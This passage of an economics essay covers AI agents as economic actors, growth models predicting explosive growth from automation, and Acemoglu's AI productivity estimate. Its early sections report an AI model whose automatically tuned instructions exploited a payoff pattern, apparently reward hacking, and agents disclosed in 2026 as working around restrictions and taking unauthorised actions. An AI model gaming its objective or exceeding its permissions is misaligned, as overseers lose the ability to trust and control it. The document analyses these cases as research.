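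Two models from Anthropic fitted the prediction less well. Claude Opus 4.8's switching point was within 0.03 of the prediction on average, but it also paid the fee in 46% of the cases where paying left it worse off. Claude Fable 5 paid in 98% of those cases, although it correctly identified the more profitable option whenever asked. In some of their explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. But a fixed preference for helping others doesn't explain how Fable 5 behaved in both the scripted cases and the full game, where the partner was not following a script. In the full game, it almost stopped paying once the fee reached 0.15, even though a pair that both paid would have come out ahead with any fee below 0.30.

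The same experiments produced a small example of Christiano's first worry. When an automatic procedure rewrote the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the model almost stopped looking for the danger. In the games used for tuning, the dangerous option always had the highest visible payoff, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. Success fell to zero when Malenfant reversed the pattern, but until then a principal who paid only for results would have seen a perfect record.

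How experimenters present an incentive also matters. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models and found that adding incentive language to the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. Su treats these resources as a possible reward, but the result doesn't show that they motivate the models, since a program with more computing power can do more anyway. Malenfant's payoffs probably had an effect because they were part of the task.

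Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. A language model picks its next word by the same logit formula that McFadden used for commuters. For models with open internal workings, the researchers could therefore read v, the value a model gives each option, directly, while McFadden had to infer it from choices. All twelve models avoided risk to some degree, ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. But reordering the options, or adding a third that was clearly worse, could change how much a model valued them. The researchers also retrained one model to show whatever attitude to risk they specified.

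That last result limits what economists can carry over from one AI system to the next. Attitudes to risk in a human population change slowly, so an economist can measure them this year and use them in a forecast, but a developer can change an AI system's attitudes in an afternoon. Because those attitudes are part of the policy, they do not meet Lucas's standard of parameters that stay fixed when policy changes.

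### The misbehaviour disclosed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their AI agents had worked around restrictions or taken unauthorised actions on outside systems. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists already have the right tools for such behaviour. They define agency loss as the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did, and they recommend familiar remedies such as better monitoring and rewards tied to outcomes. Monitoring should help regardless of what the agent wants, but rewards help only if the agent values them, and the experiments with Fable 5 show that a developer can't assume that it does.

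The disclosures don't show how large agency losses are. Suppose a developer reports 20 cases from 10 million tasks. If it notices every case, the rate is two in a million, but if it notices one in a hundred, the rate is one in 5,000. Some of the disclosed cases came from tests, which may be more or less demanding than ordinary use. To estimate a loss, an economist would also need to know how much harm each case did and the value of the tasks that went well. The reported harm was mostly small, as Hanson would expect, but these agents had limited access and people could shut them down. An economist could learn very little about a rare and very large loss from an average of such cases.

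It is also unclear whether the agents earned any rent, since most kept nothing when the task ended. The cases are more informative about the theory's assumption that the principal knows every action open to the agent. That assumption is already false, because developers, who know their own systems better than anyone else, did not foresee some of the things their agents did.

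## Growth models and the prediction of explosive growth from AI

World output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it every 23 years. At 30% a year it would double in less than three. Economists who write about AI usually call growth of 30% or more explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count growth as explosive only when output rises 30% above its previous peak, which excludes recovery from a disaster. They derive explosive growth from the equations economists already use for ordinary growth, adding the premise that machines can do the work people do. They give explosive growth by 2100 about even odds, and concede that the prediction uses growth models outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

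### When machines can do all the work

If a country saves 20% of its output and owns buildings and equipment worth 2.5 times its yearly output, it invests 8% of the value of that capital each year. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, capital grows by 3%. With a fixed number of workers, 3% more capital adds only about 1% to output. The next year's investment is therefore smaller relative to capital, and growth slows until saving only replaces what wears out. In models like this, growth lasts only if the population keeps growing or technology keeps improving.

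If machines can do all the work, as in Hanson's em economy, 3% more capital adds 3% to output and growth no longer fades:

growth = saving rate × yearly output per dollar of capital − wear

With the same figures, though, growth is still only 3% a year. To reach 30%, a dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year instead of 40 cents. So full automation makes growth explosive only if the machines that replace people are also cheap compared with what they produce.

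Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap they might be. They took a best guess of the human brain's computing power, 10^15 operations a second, and calculated that an AI worker with the same power would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If we ignore wear, their model gives roughly:

growth = 30% × saving rate × ($150,000 / cost of an AI worker)^0.7

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if people save 20% |
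| --- | --- |
| $150,000 | 6% a year |
| $15,000 | 30% a year |
| $1,500 | 150% a year |

Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times as high, which would put the economy in the top row. But chips have been halving in price about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall from the top row to the middle one in about eight years. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year through wear, people would have to save 40% of output to get 30% growth. Some East Asian countries have saved that much. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies.

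A subtler objection is that explosive growth would require each person to consume much more. When a population doubles along with its machines, output can double without anyone consuming more, but if only the number of AI workers doubles, each person has to consume twice as much for output to double. Erdil and Besiroglu think this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't also speed up research. But they argue that raising everyone to the standard of living of their country's richest residents would multiply output enormously without any new technology.

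### When machines do the research as well

The other derivation brings in ideas, meaning inventions and methods that let the same inputs produce more. Counting machines and AI workers together as inputs:

output = ideas × inputs^β

If a second factory with the same equipment and staff produces as much as the first, β is 1. It is lower if production also needs something nobody can duplicate, such as land. Research has diminishing returns of its own, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' 2020 estimates for the American economy imply that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. If we call this number r, and the economy spends constant shares of its output on research and on new inputs, growth accelerates when:

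r + β > 1

Suppose that inputs and research effort both double. If β is 1, output eventually rises to 2.5 times its original level, because 2^1.32 is about 2.5. Reinvesting that output raises inputs and research to 2.5 times their original levels, which raises output to 3.3 times its original level, and so on. If β is 0.6, the first doubling raises output only 1.9-fold, and each round is smaller than the last. With r at 0.32, the dividing line between these two cases is a β of 0.68.

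The same condition helps explain why growth has not already exploded. People can invest in more machines but not in more people, and β for machines alone is about a third. Adding 0.32 gives roughly 0.65, well short of 1.

Some AI researchers expect a faster loop that needs no new factories. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who then write better software. Since no other input grows in this loop, r has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, meaning that doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. For the whole economy, r is far below 1, but AI software has improved much faster than economy-wide productivity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that it has probably also improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies an r above 1.

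*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedback loops. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors is enough to produce a singularity within six years, meaning a point at which the equations give infinite output.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether an r measured from the past applies here, since only so much research can run in parallel. Ord (2026) objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual equations ignore how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years. But if training a new system always takes at least a month, the fifth round and every later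 one take a month each. If every round brings the same percentage improvement, growth from then on is exponential and never reaches a singularity. Ord's argument doesn't rule out growth of 30%, since that requires only a few fast rounds.

### A population forecast for November 2026

Scientists have already tried to predict the future with a growth law of this accelerating kind. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

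population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the predicted population doubles each time the remaining years halve. It therefore becomes infinite at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, with a stated margin of about five and a half years either way.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
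| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, until the mid-1990s, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. When the final day arrived, there were a little over 8 billion. But growth had stopped following the formula much earlier. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000. In 1990, the forecast would still have looked good to anyone who checked only the total, even though the process behind it had changed a quarter of a century earlier.

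Von Foerster and his colleagues had little economic theory behind their curve, but Michael Kremer supplied a theory in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use every invention, so twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast. He combined this with Malthus's theory, in which better technology supports more people. The larger population then improves technology faster, so the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which produces the 1960 curve.

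Besides the curve, Kremer had evidence from populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the regions with more people had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa ranked first in both, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

The pattern broke because richer and better-educated parents chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. Kremer included this in a fuller version of his model, but by 1993 he could see it in the data. Von Foerster could not have predicted it from the earlier population totals. Haavelmo's warning about trends applies here, since for two thousand years hardly any society had been rich enough for the change to show.

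Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI would restore the link between output and the number of workers. An economy can use its extra output to build AI workers, whatever parents decide about children. Their theory also accounts for the slowdown, because fewer new people means fewer new researchers. But the population forecast failed when a link that had looked secure broke, and another could break in an automated economy. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the beginning of farming, with one such obstacle on the way. From this, they roughly estimate a 40% chance that a new one appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They then lower the figure because they can't identify an obstacle that looks strong enough.

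### Weak links

Both derivations assume that machines take over all the work that matters. If some of it is left to people, the result depends, as it did with very cheap electricity, on how easily inputs can replace one another. With two inputs and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

output = 1 / (weight of A / amount of A + weight of B / amount of B)

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and there is one unit of each input, so output is 1. If A becomes unlimited, the first fraction falls to zero and output only doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2. If A's weight is 0.9 instead, output rises to 1/0.1 = 10.

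Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula, where s is the share of total cost that goes to the unlimited input and σ is the elasticity of substitution:

rise in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, 2% of cost | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All desk work, a third of cost | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
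| Half of all inputs | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine-tenths of all inputs | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks weak links, because they limit output as the weakest link limits a chain's strength. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example of inverting matrices. Computers do this very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

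The table assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose that people do all the work at first, and machines then take over nine-tenths of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. If everyone moves to the remaining tenth, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers, and output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu use the 100-fold figure. The actual rise would probably be between tenfold and 100-fold, because people may be less productive in their new jobs, such as an accountant who retrains as an electrician.

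Weak links also affect when the growth comes. Suppose that machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output quadruples each time the remaining tasks halve. The first halving takes 50 years, so output grows by an average of 2.8% a year. Going from the last 10% of tasks to the last 5% takes only five years, so growth averages 32% a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth over those five years averages 22% a year. If machines can never do the last 5% of tasks, growth from automation stops once they have taken over the other 95%.

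Jones and Tonetti built a fuller model in which automation also speeds up research. They set σ at 0.3 and fitted the rest to American data since 1950. If machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be with no acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

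One number in the model combines all the feedback, and growth eventually explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. Correcting a small error in the data could therefore raise the slow case above 1, though this would hardly change the model's predictions for the next few decades. Some of the data are rough. Jones and Tonetti estimated what share of tasks machines had taken over by each date by asking ChatGPT to research the question, which they call a "heroic measurement".

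*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of Jones's argument but still predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects machines to take over tasks sooner than Jones assumes. These critics could be right about the date even if the formula is correct.

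### Evidence from wages and machines

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution many times, but usually between capital and labour rather than between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey supporting an average of 0.3 and later studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87. If nine-tenths of inputs became unlimited, output would rise less than sevenfold with an elasticity of 0.45 and about five-millionfold with an elasticity of 0.87. Even a much narrower range could leave economists unable to tell a large boom from an economic transformation.

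The estimates also come from economies in which labour earned most of the income and machines could do only some jobs. Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between tasks must be harder than these estimates suggest, because part of what economists measured was machines taking over tasks from people. This is a good reason to choose a low elasticity for tasks that remain human, but it is little help in predicting how many will remain. If none do, the elasticity no longer matters much. The estimate of r has a similar limitation because it is based on human researchers whose numbers grew slowly.

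The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that don't require knowing these parameters in advance. If information technology can easily replace other inputs, people should buy so much more of it as it gets cheaper that its share of income rises. Capital's share should also rise, and productivity should grow faster. When Nordhaus checked such indicators, most were evidence against an approaching singularity, and those that supported one were changing so slowly that it would be about a century away.

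Jones and Tonetti have more recent data for two of them. Capital's share of income in American private business was 33% in both 1975 and 2000 and had risen to 42% by 2023, as we would expect from a shift towards machines. But capital's share can rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition. Computers' share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%. It has therefore fallen overall as computing became cheaper, which suggests an elasticity below 1.

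With a fixed set of uses and an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in computing relative to total output would cut computing's share to about a hundredth of its earlier level. The actual share fell by less than a third while computing power grew enormously, so people must have kept finding new uses for computers, even though weak links limited the gain from each one.

Nordhaus's indicators may not give much warning of explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will.

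### AI research at Anthropic

A more direct test is to study a company that uses AI to develop AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

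The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine much of the other evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying that the details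 could help other companies go faster.

Even so, the result is evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which was only an assumption when economists first wrote these models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute any faster than before. The speed-up also surprised some informed observers, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

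But a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop is explosive, because any good tool can speed up research once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds faster progress on three of four measures, but links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which could have been a single step. For the software loop to explode, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner even if the number of chips stays the same. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so its record can't show what would have happened without that growth. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though it had little confidence in this.

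The same research shows signs of weak links. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, while the company's models improved only twice as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and people may have overestimated their own gains. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, used the amount of code merged, which is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was of the same quality, every standard model of substitution that Kwa tried implied that the coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. On either measure, most of the gain in one part of the job seems to disappear before it reaches the final product, as the weak-links formula would predict.

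### What the forecasts depend on

Most economists in this debate agree on what would happen if machines could do every essential task. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed the theory and found models in which growth rises moderately, settles at a much higher rate, or accelerates without limit. The outcome depends mainly on how completely capital can replace labour, both in producing goods and in research.

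In a 2025 paper, Pascual Restrepo assumed that computers can do all valuable work and that computing power keeps expanding. He distinguished bottleneck work, which the economy can't grow without, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and its growth then follows the growth of computing power. People may still do supplementary work, such as acting in plays or cutting hair, without slowing growth. This weakens the common objection that jobs machines never do will limit growth, because such jobs do so only if the rest of the economy depends on them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that could resist automation include rewiring an old building and calming a confused patient at night. Rewiring is probably bottleneck work, because many economies couldn't grow for long without electricians.

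In Restrepo's result, the growth rate depends on how fast people can add computing power. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the historical growth of computing power at 20% to 30% a year and expect output growth to rise towards that rate. They don't rely on research to raise growth further, so they don't need to assume anything about r, but they do assume that energy and other hardware keep up with the chips.

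Erdil and Besiroglu checked some of these physical limits. People use roughly a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and have built on between 1% and 2% of the habitable land. Even if output needed land in proportion, it could rise more than 50-fold, which would take about 15 years at 30% a year. Physical limits would therefore allow such growth to start but end it fairly soon. How fast people can build is a harder question. China's economy sustained growth of around 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, and explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate. AI would help with construction, but China had the advantage of copying factories that already existed elsewhere.

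Automation could also be complete but slow. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years is growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider such a long delay implausible because the computing power available for AI has grown so quickly.

Governments might forbid some uses of AI or limit the size of AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, rather than to nuclear power, which regulators slowed. They argue that the gain from full automation would be so large that some country would always go ahead. They cite Britain's attempts to keep its textile machinery and skilled workers at home, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s. But slowing growth is easier than stopping a technology. Data centres, power lines and factories need permits, as reactors did, and a rule that doubles construction time could keep growth below 30%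 even if no government wants to ban anything.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge most of those they assess "unlikely" to block explosive growth. This doesn't make explosive growth likely, because if nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of being decisive, there would be only a 39% chance that none was. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against treating the objections as independent, since a low elasticity of substitution would strengthen several of them at once.

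## Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of AI's effect on productivity

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, based his forecast on what language models could already do, whereas models of explosive growth usually assume machines that can do all the work. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), he multiplied together a few published measurements, which kept his forecast closer to the data than most forecasts about new technologies. He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all inputs combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

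### The arithmetic

Suppose an economy produces $1,000. Acemoglu attributes $199 of that to tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them. He estimates that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23% of these tasks, worth $46. Labour accounts for 53.5% of that amount, or $24.50, and AI saves 27% of the labour, or $6.60. By the cost-share rule, a saving of $6.60 in $1,000 raises output by 0.66%.

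Together, the last two percentages give an average cost saving of about 14%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists labour's share as 53.5%. An earlier draft used 57%, which gives a ten-year productivity gain of 0.7%, and people still quote both results.

The 19.9% exposure figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people and the language model GPT-4 rate thousands of job tasks in 2023. Their main test was whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. Nobody timed the tasks, so the ratings are opinions about what is possible.

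The 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated how much vision work American firms could profitably automate at existing costs. The share of profitable tasks could be quite different for language models, which are another kind of AI. A bakery that wants a camera to spot spoiled ingredients may have to pay someone to build and train the system, but it can rent a language model to help with letters for a few dollars a month.

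The 27% saving is the average of results from two experiments, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer service (14%). The writers took 40% less time, but the call-centre staff solved 14% more problems an hour, which saves only 12% of the time. Correcting this lowers the average to 26%. A larger discrepancy is between the 27% average and the threshold used by Eloundou's raters, who counted a task as exposed if AI could save half the time. Using a 50% saving would raise the forecast to 1.2%, though the 27% figure has the advantage of being based on measurements.

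Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In a hard-to-learn task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right answer depends on context and there may be no clear measure of success. Allowing for such tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53%. To illustrate, if a quarter of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on it as on the rest, the gain would fall from 0.66% to 0.54%.

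GDP would rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. For comparison, American GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the formula and got a gain ten times as large. Here is what happens when each of their inputs replaces Acemoglu's:

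| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.66% |
| Exposed tasks: 60% instead of 19.9% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share: 50% instead of 23% | 1.4% |
| Labour saving: 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share: 57% instead of 53.5% | 0.7% |
| All four | 6.8% |

No single change more than triples the result. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, but the values they found in the literature give a range from 0.07 to 1.24.

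Aghion and Bunel's best-founded change is to the profitable share. Svanberg's group had projected that if costs fell by 22% a year, as computing costs had been doing, about half of the exposed vision tasks would become profitable to automate within ten years. By using 23%, Acemoglu in effect assumes that costs won't fall. The 60% exposure figure is weaker, because it comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and a job that relies on such abilities can still include many tasks AI can't do. For the labour saving, Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrowly defined.

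Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also adapted the method. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour). In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues put the labour productivity gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States and Britain. They put Acemoglu's forecast at about 0.1 points on the same measure.

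The estimates differ partly because Acemoglu counts only the wages saved when a worker finishes faster, while Filippucci and colleagues assume that the worker also frees a desk and a computer sooner. They therefore apply their 30% saving to all costs, which makes it about twice as large as Acemoglu's 14%. They also replace his profitable share with a forecast of the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. For the United States, the forecast is about 30% if AI spreads like electricity and about 60% if it spreads like mobile phones. They assume that these firms will use AI for every exposed task, which seems generous.

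By 2026 some economists preferred scenarios to a single forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030. In the modest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7%, about as much as Acemoglu estimated, but over six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, TFP has risen by 13.4%, and GDP is growing at 15% a year.

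### Measurements that go out of date

Of Acemoglu's four inputs, only labour's share mainly describes the economy. The other three describe AI as it was between about 2020 and 2024. Using them to forecast to 2034 is a bit like estimating in 1905 how many journeys people would make by car, based on the speed, price and reliability of the cars then on sale. The measurements may be accurate, but they stop being relevant when the technology changes within the forecast period.

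Better AI could raise three of the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate at once, so errors in them may be less likely to cancel than independent errors, which often partly do. The formula multiplies these inputs. If exposure, the profitable share and the labour saving are all 1.5 times what Acemoglu assumed, the productivity gain over ten years is 2.2% instead of 0.66%.

Exposure has almost certainly risen since Eloundou's raters judged what a language model of 2023 could do, alone or with extra software. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even for the 2023 models, Filippucci and colleagues show that estimated exposure ranged from about 50% to 80% in the most exposed industries, and from about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction, depending on how much extra software the raters assumed.

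The savings may be out of date too. An experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that each year of progress in the best models cut the time people needed for a task by a further 8%. The paper projects an average productivity gain of 175%, puts that figure into the formula as the saving, and drops the profitable share, which gives a TFP gain of about 20% over the decade. But the formula needs the share of time saved, and a worker who becomes 175% more productive saves 64%. With that figure, and if people do the same amount of each task as before, the TFP gain is about 8%. It falls below 2% if only 23% of the tasks are profitable.

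By the same reasoning, even free AI would add only about 2.5% if firms used it in no more tasks than Acemoglu expects. If they used it in all the exposed tasks, it would add about 12%. Much larger gains would require AI to do more kinds of work, or people to buy far more of whatever gets cheaper.

Anthropic used records of conversations with its model Claude to estimate a productivity gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Acemoglu assumed similar exposure to AI but very different speed-ups. Claude's users seemed to finish tasks 9 to 12 times as fast, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the experiments. The conversation records may overstate the speed-up, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well and the records leave out the time they spend checking its answers.

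Jones and Tonetti raise a different problem with assuming a fixed saving. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. Its saving then grows as the machine gets cheaper. Suppose a task costs $10 either way when the firm switches, and the cost of using AI then falls by 30% a year. The firm saves $3 after one year and more than $8 after five. An experiment that compares workers with and without AI at one date can't measure how the saving grows.

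Acemoglu answered some of these objections in an interview in Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He said that most research on AI and productivity covers easy, well-defined tasks, which are not representative of the economy. If AI spreads to harder work, exposure will rise but the average saving may fall. He also accepted that AI could bring huge gains if it came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he doubted that AGI was near. He therefore disagrees with the optimists largely about what AI will be able to do, and less about what would follow from it.

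In an autumn 2026 essay, Acemoglu conceded that models had improved faster than he expected. According to Inc. Russia, he kept his forecast because there were still few applications that firms could easily adopt and that changed how they work. He also explained the profitable share differently. He wrote that AI could do about 20% of work, but that firms would automate only a quarter of that within ten years, judging by how slowly electricity and computers had spread. That quarter is close to Svanberg's 23%, but it now depends on how quickly firms change their habits rather than on the cost of a vision system. He noted that power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, yet only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. Firms will have to reorganise for AI as they did for electric motors, but they already have the computers and internet connections, so the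 comparison seems too pessimistic in that respect.

### New tasks and faster research

The estimate covers AI taking over tasks and AI helping people with tasks they already do. Acemoglu's theory also allows for new tasks and products, but he gives them no positive value in the total. He told Lichtenberg that new tasks are the real route to AI that complements people, citing podcasts as a new product that greatly increased demand for news. But he did not think anyone knew yet where the new tasks would come from. He has also warned that some could be harmful. Software that manipulates people online, for instance, could add to GDP while making those people worse off.

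Leaving out an effect that nobody can measure is the same as entering zero for it, though it is reasonable not to invent a number. The formula counts only cost savings, and a survey of American executives suggests that the omission matters. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that firms' gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting.

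Acemoglu also leaves out faster scientific research, because its benefits may take more than ten years to arrive. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that if large gains came in years 10 to 15, Acemoglu's paper would be misleading even if its wording was defensible. By 2026 AI was contributing to research. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) mention its apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and its use in studying proteins and developing better AI. But a theorem adds nothing to measured output until somebody finds a use for it, and a new drug needs years of trials. Leaving out research therefore affects a ten-year forecast less than it might seem to, though research still matters to anyone planning for 2040.

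### The record up to late 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the Census figure was a quarter by December 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69% of businesses were using AI. A firm can count as a user if a few employees draft emails with AI. Baslandze and colleagues call adoption widespread but shallow, and say that measured gains are smaller than those executives perceive.

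American labour productivity has grown well, but not unusually fast by historical standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the average since 1947. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity had risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but that a few industries accounted for most of the gain. Industries that used more AI improved faster, though this explained little of the total gain. In an article for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson found a similar link between sectors' use of AI and their productivity. The link was more than twice as strong when he left out retail, but he presented this result cautiously, since dropping a sector that doesn't fit can make a weak pattern look convincing.

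Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, so AI's contribution is probably still small. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had agreed that AI was not yet visible in the national figures, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. Revisions this large are a reason not to rely on a few quarters of data.

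GDP is even less informative about Acemoglu's forecast. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were building data centres. That construction counts towards GDP whether or not anyone later uses the computers productively, while the forecast is about the gains from using them.

Programming is probably the work that AI has changed most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The 30% is close to Acemoglu's 27%, although it measures something different. A forecaster who put the increase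 in coding activity into the formula would have greatly overestimated how much more software reaches users. But if AI later speeds up testing and design as well, the 30% will be too low.
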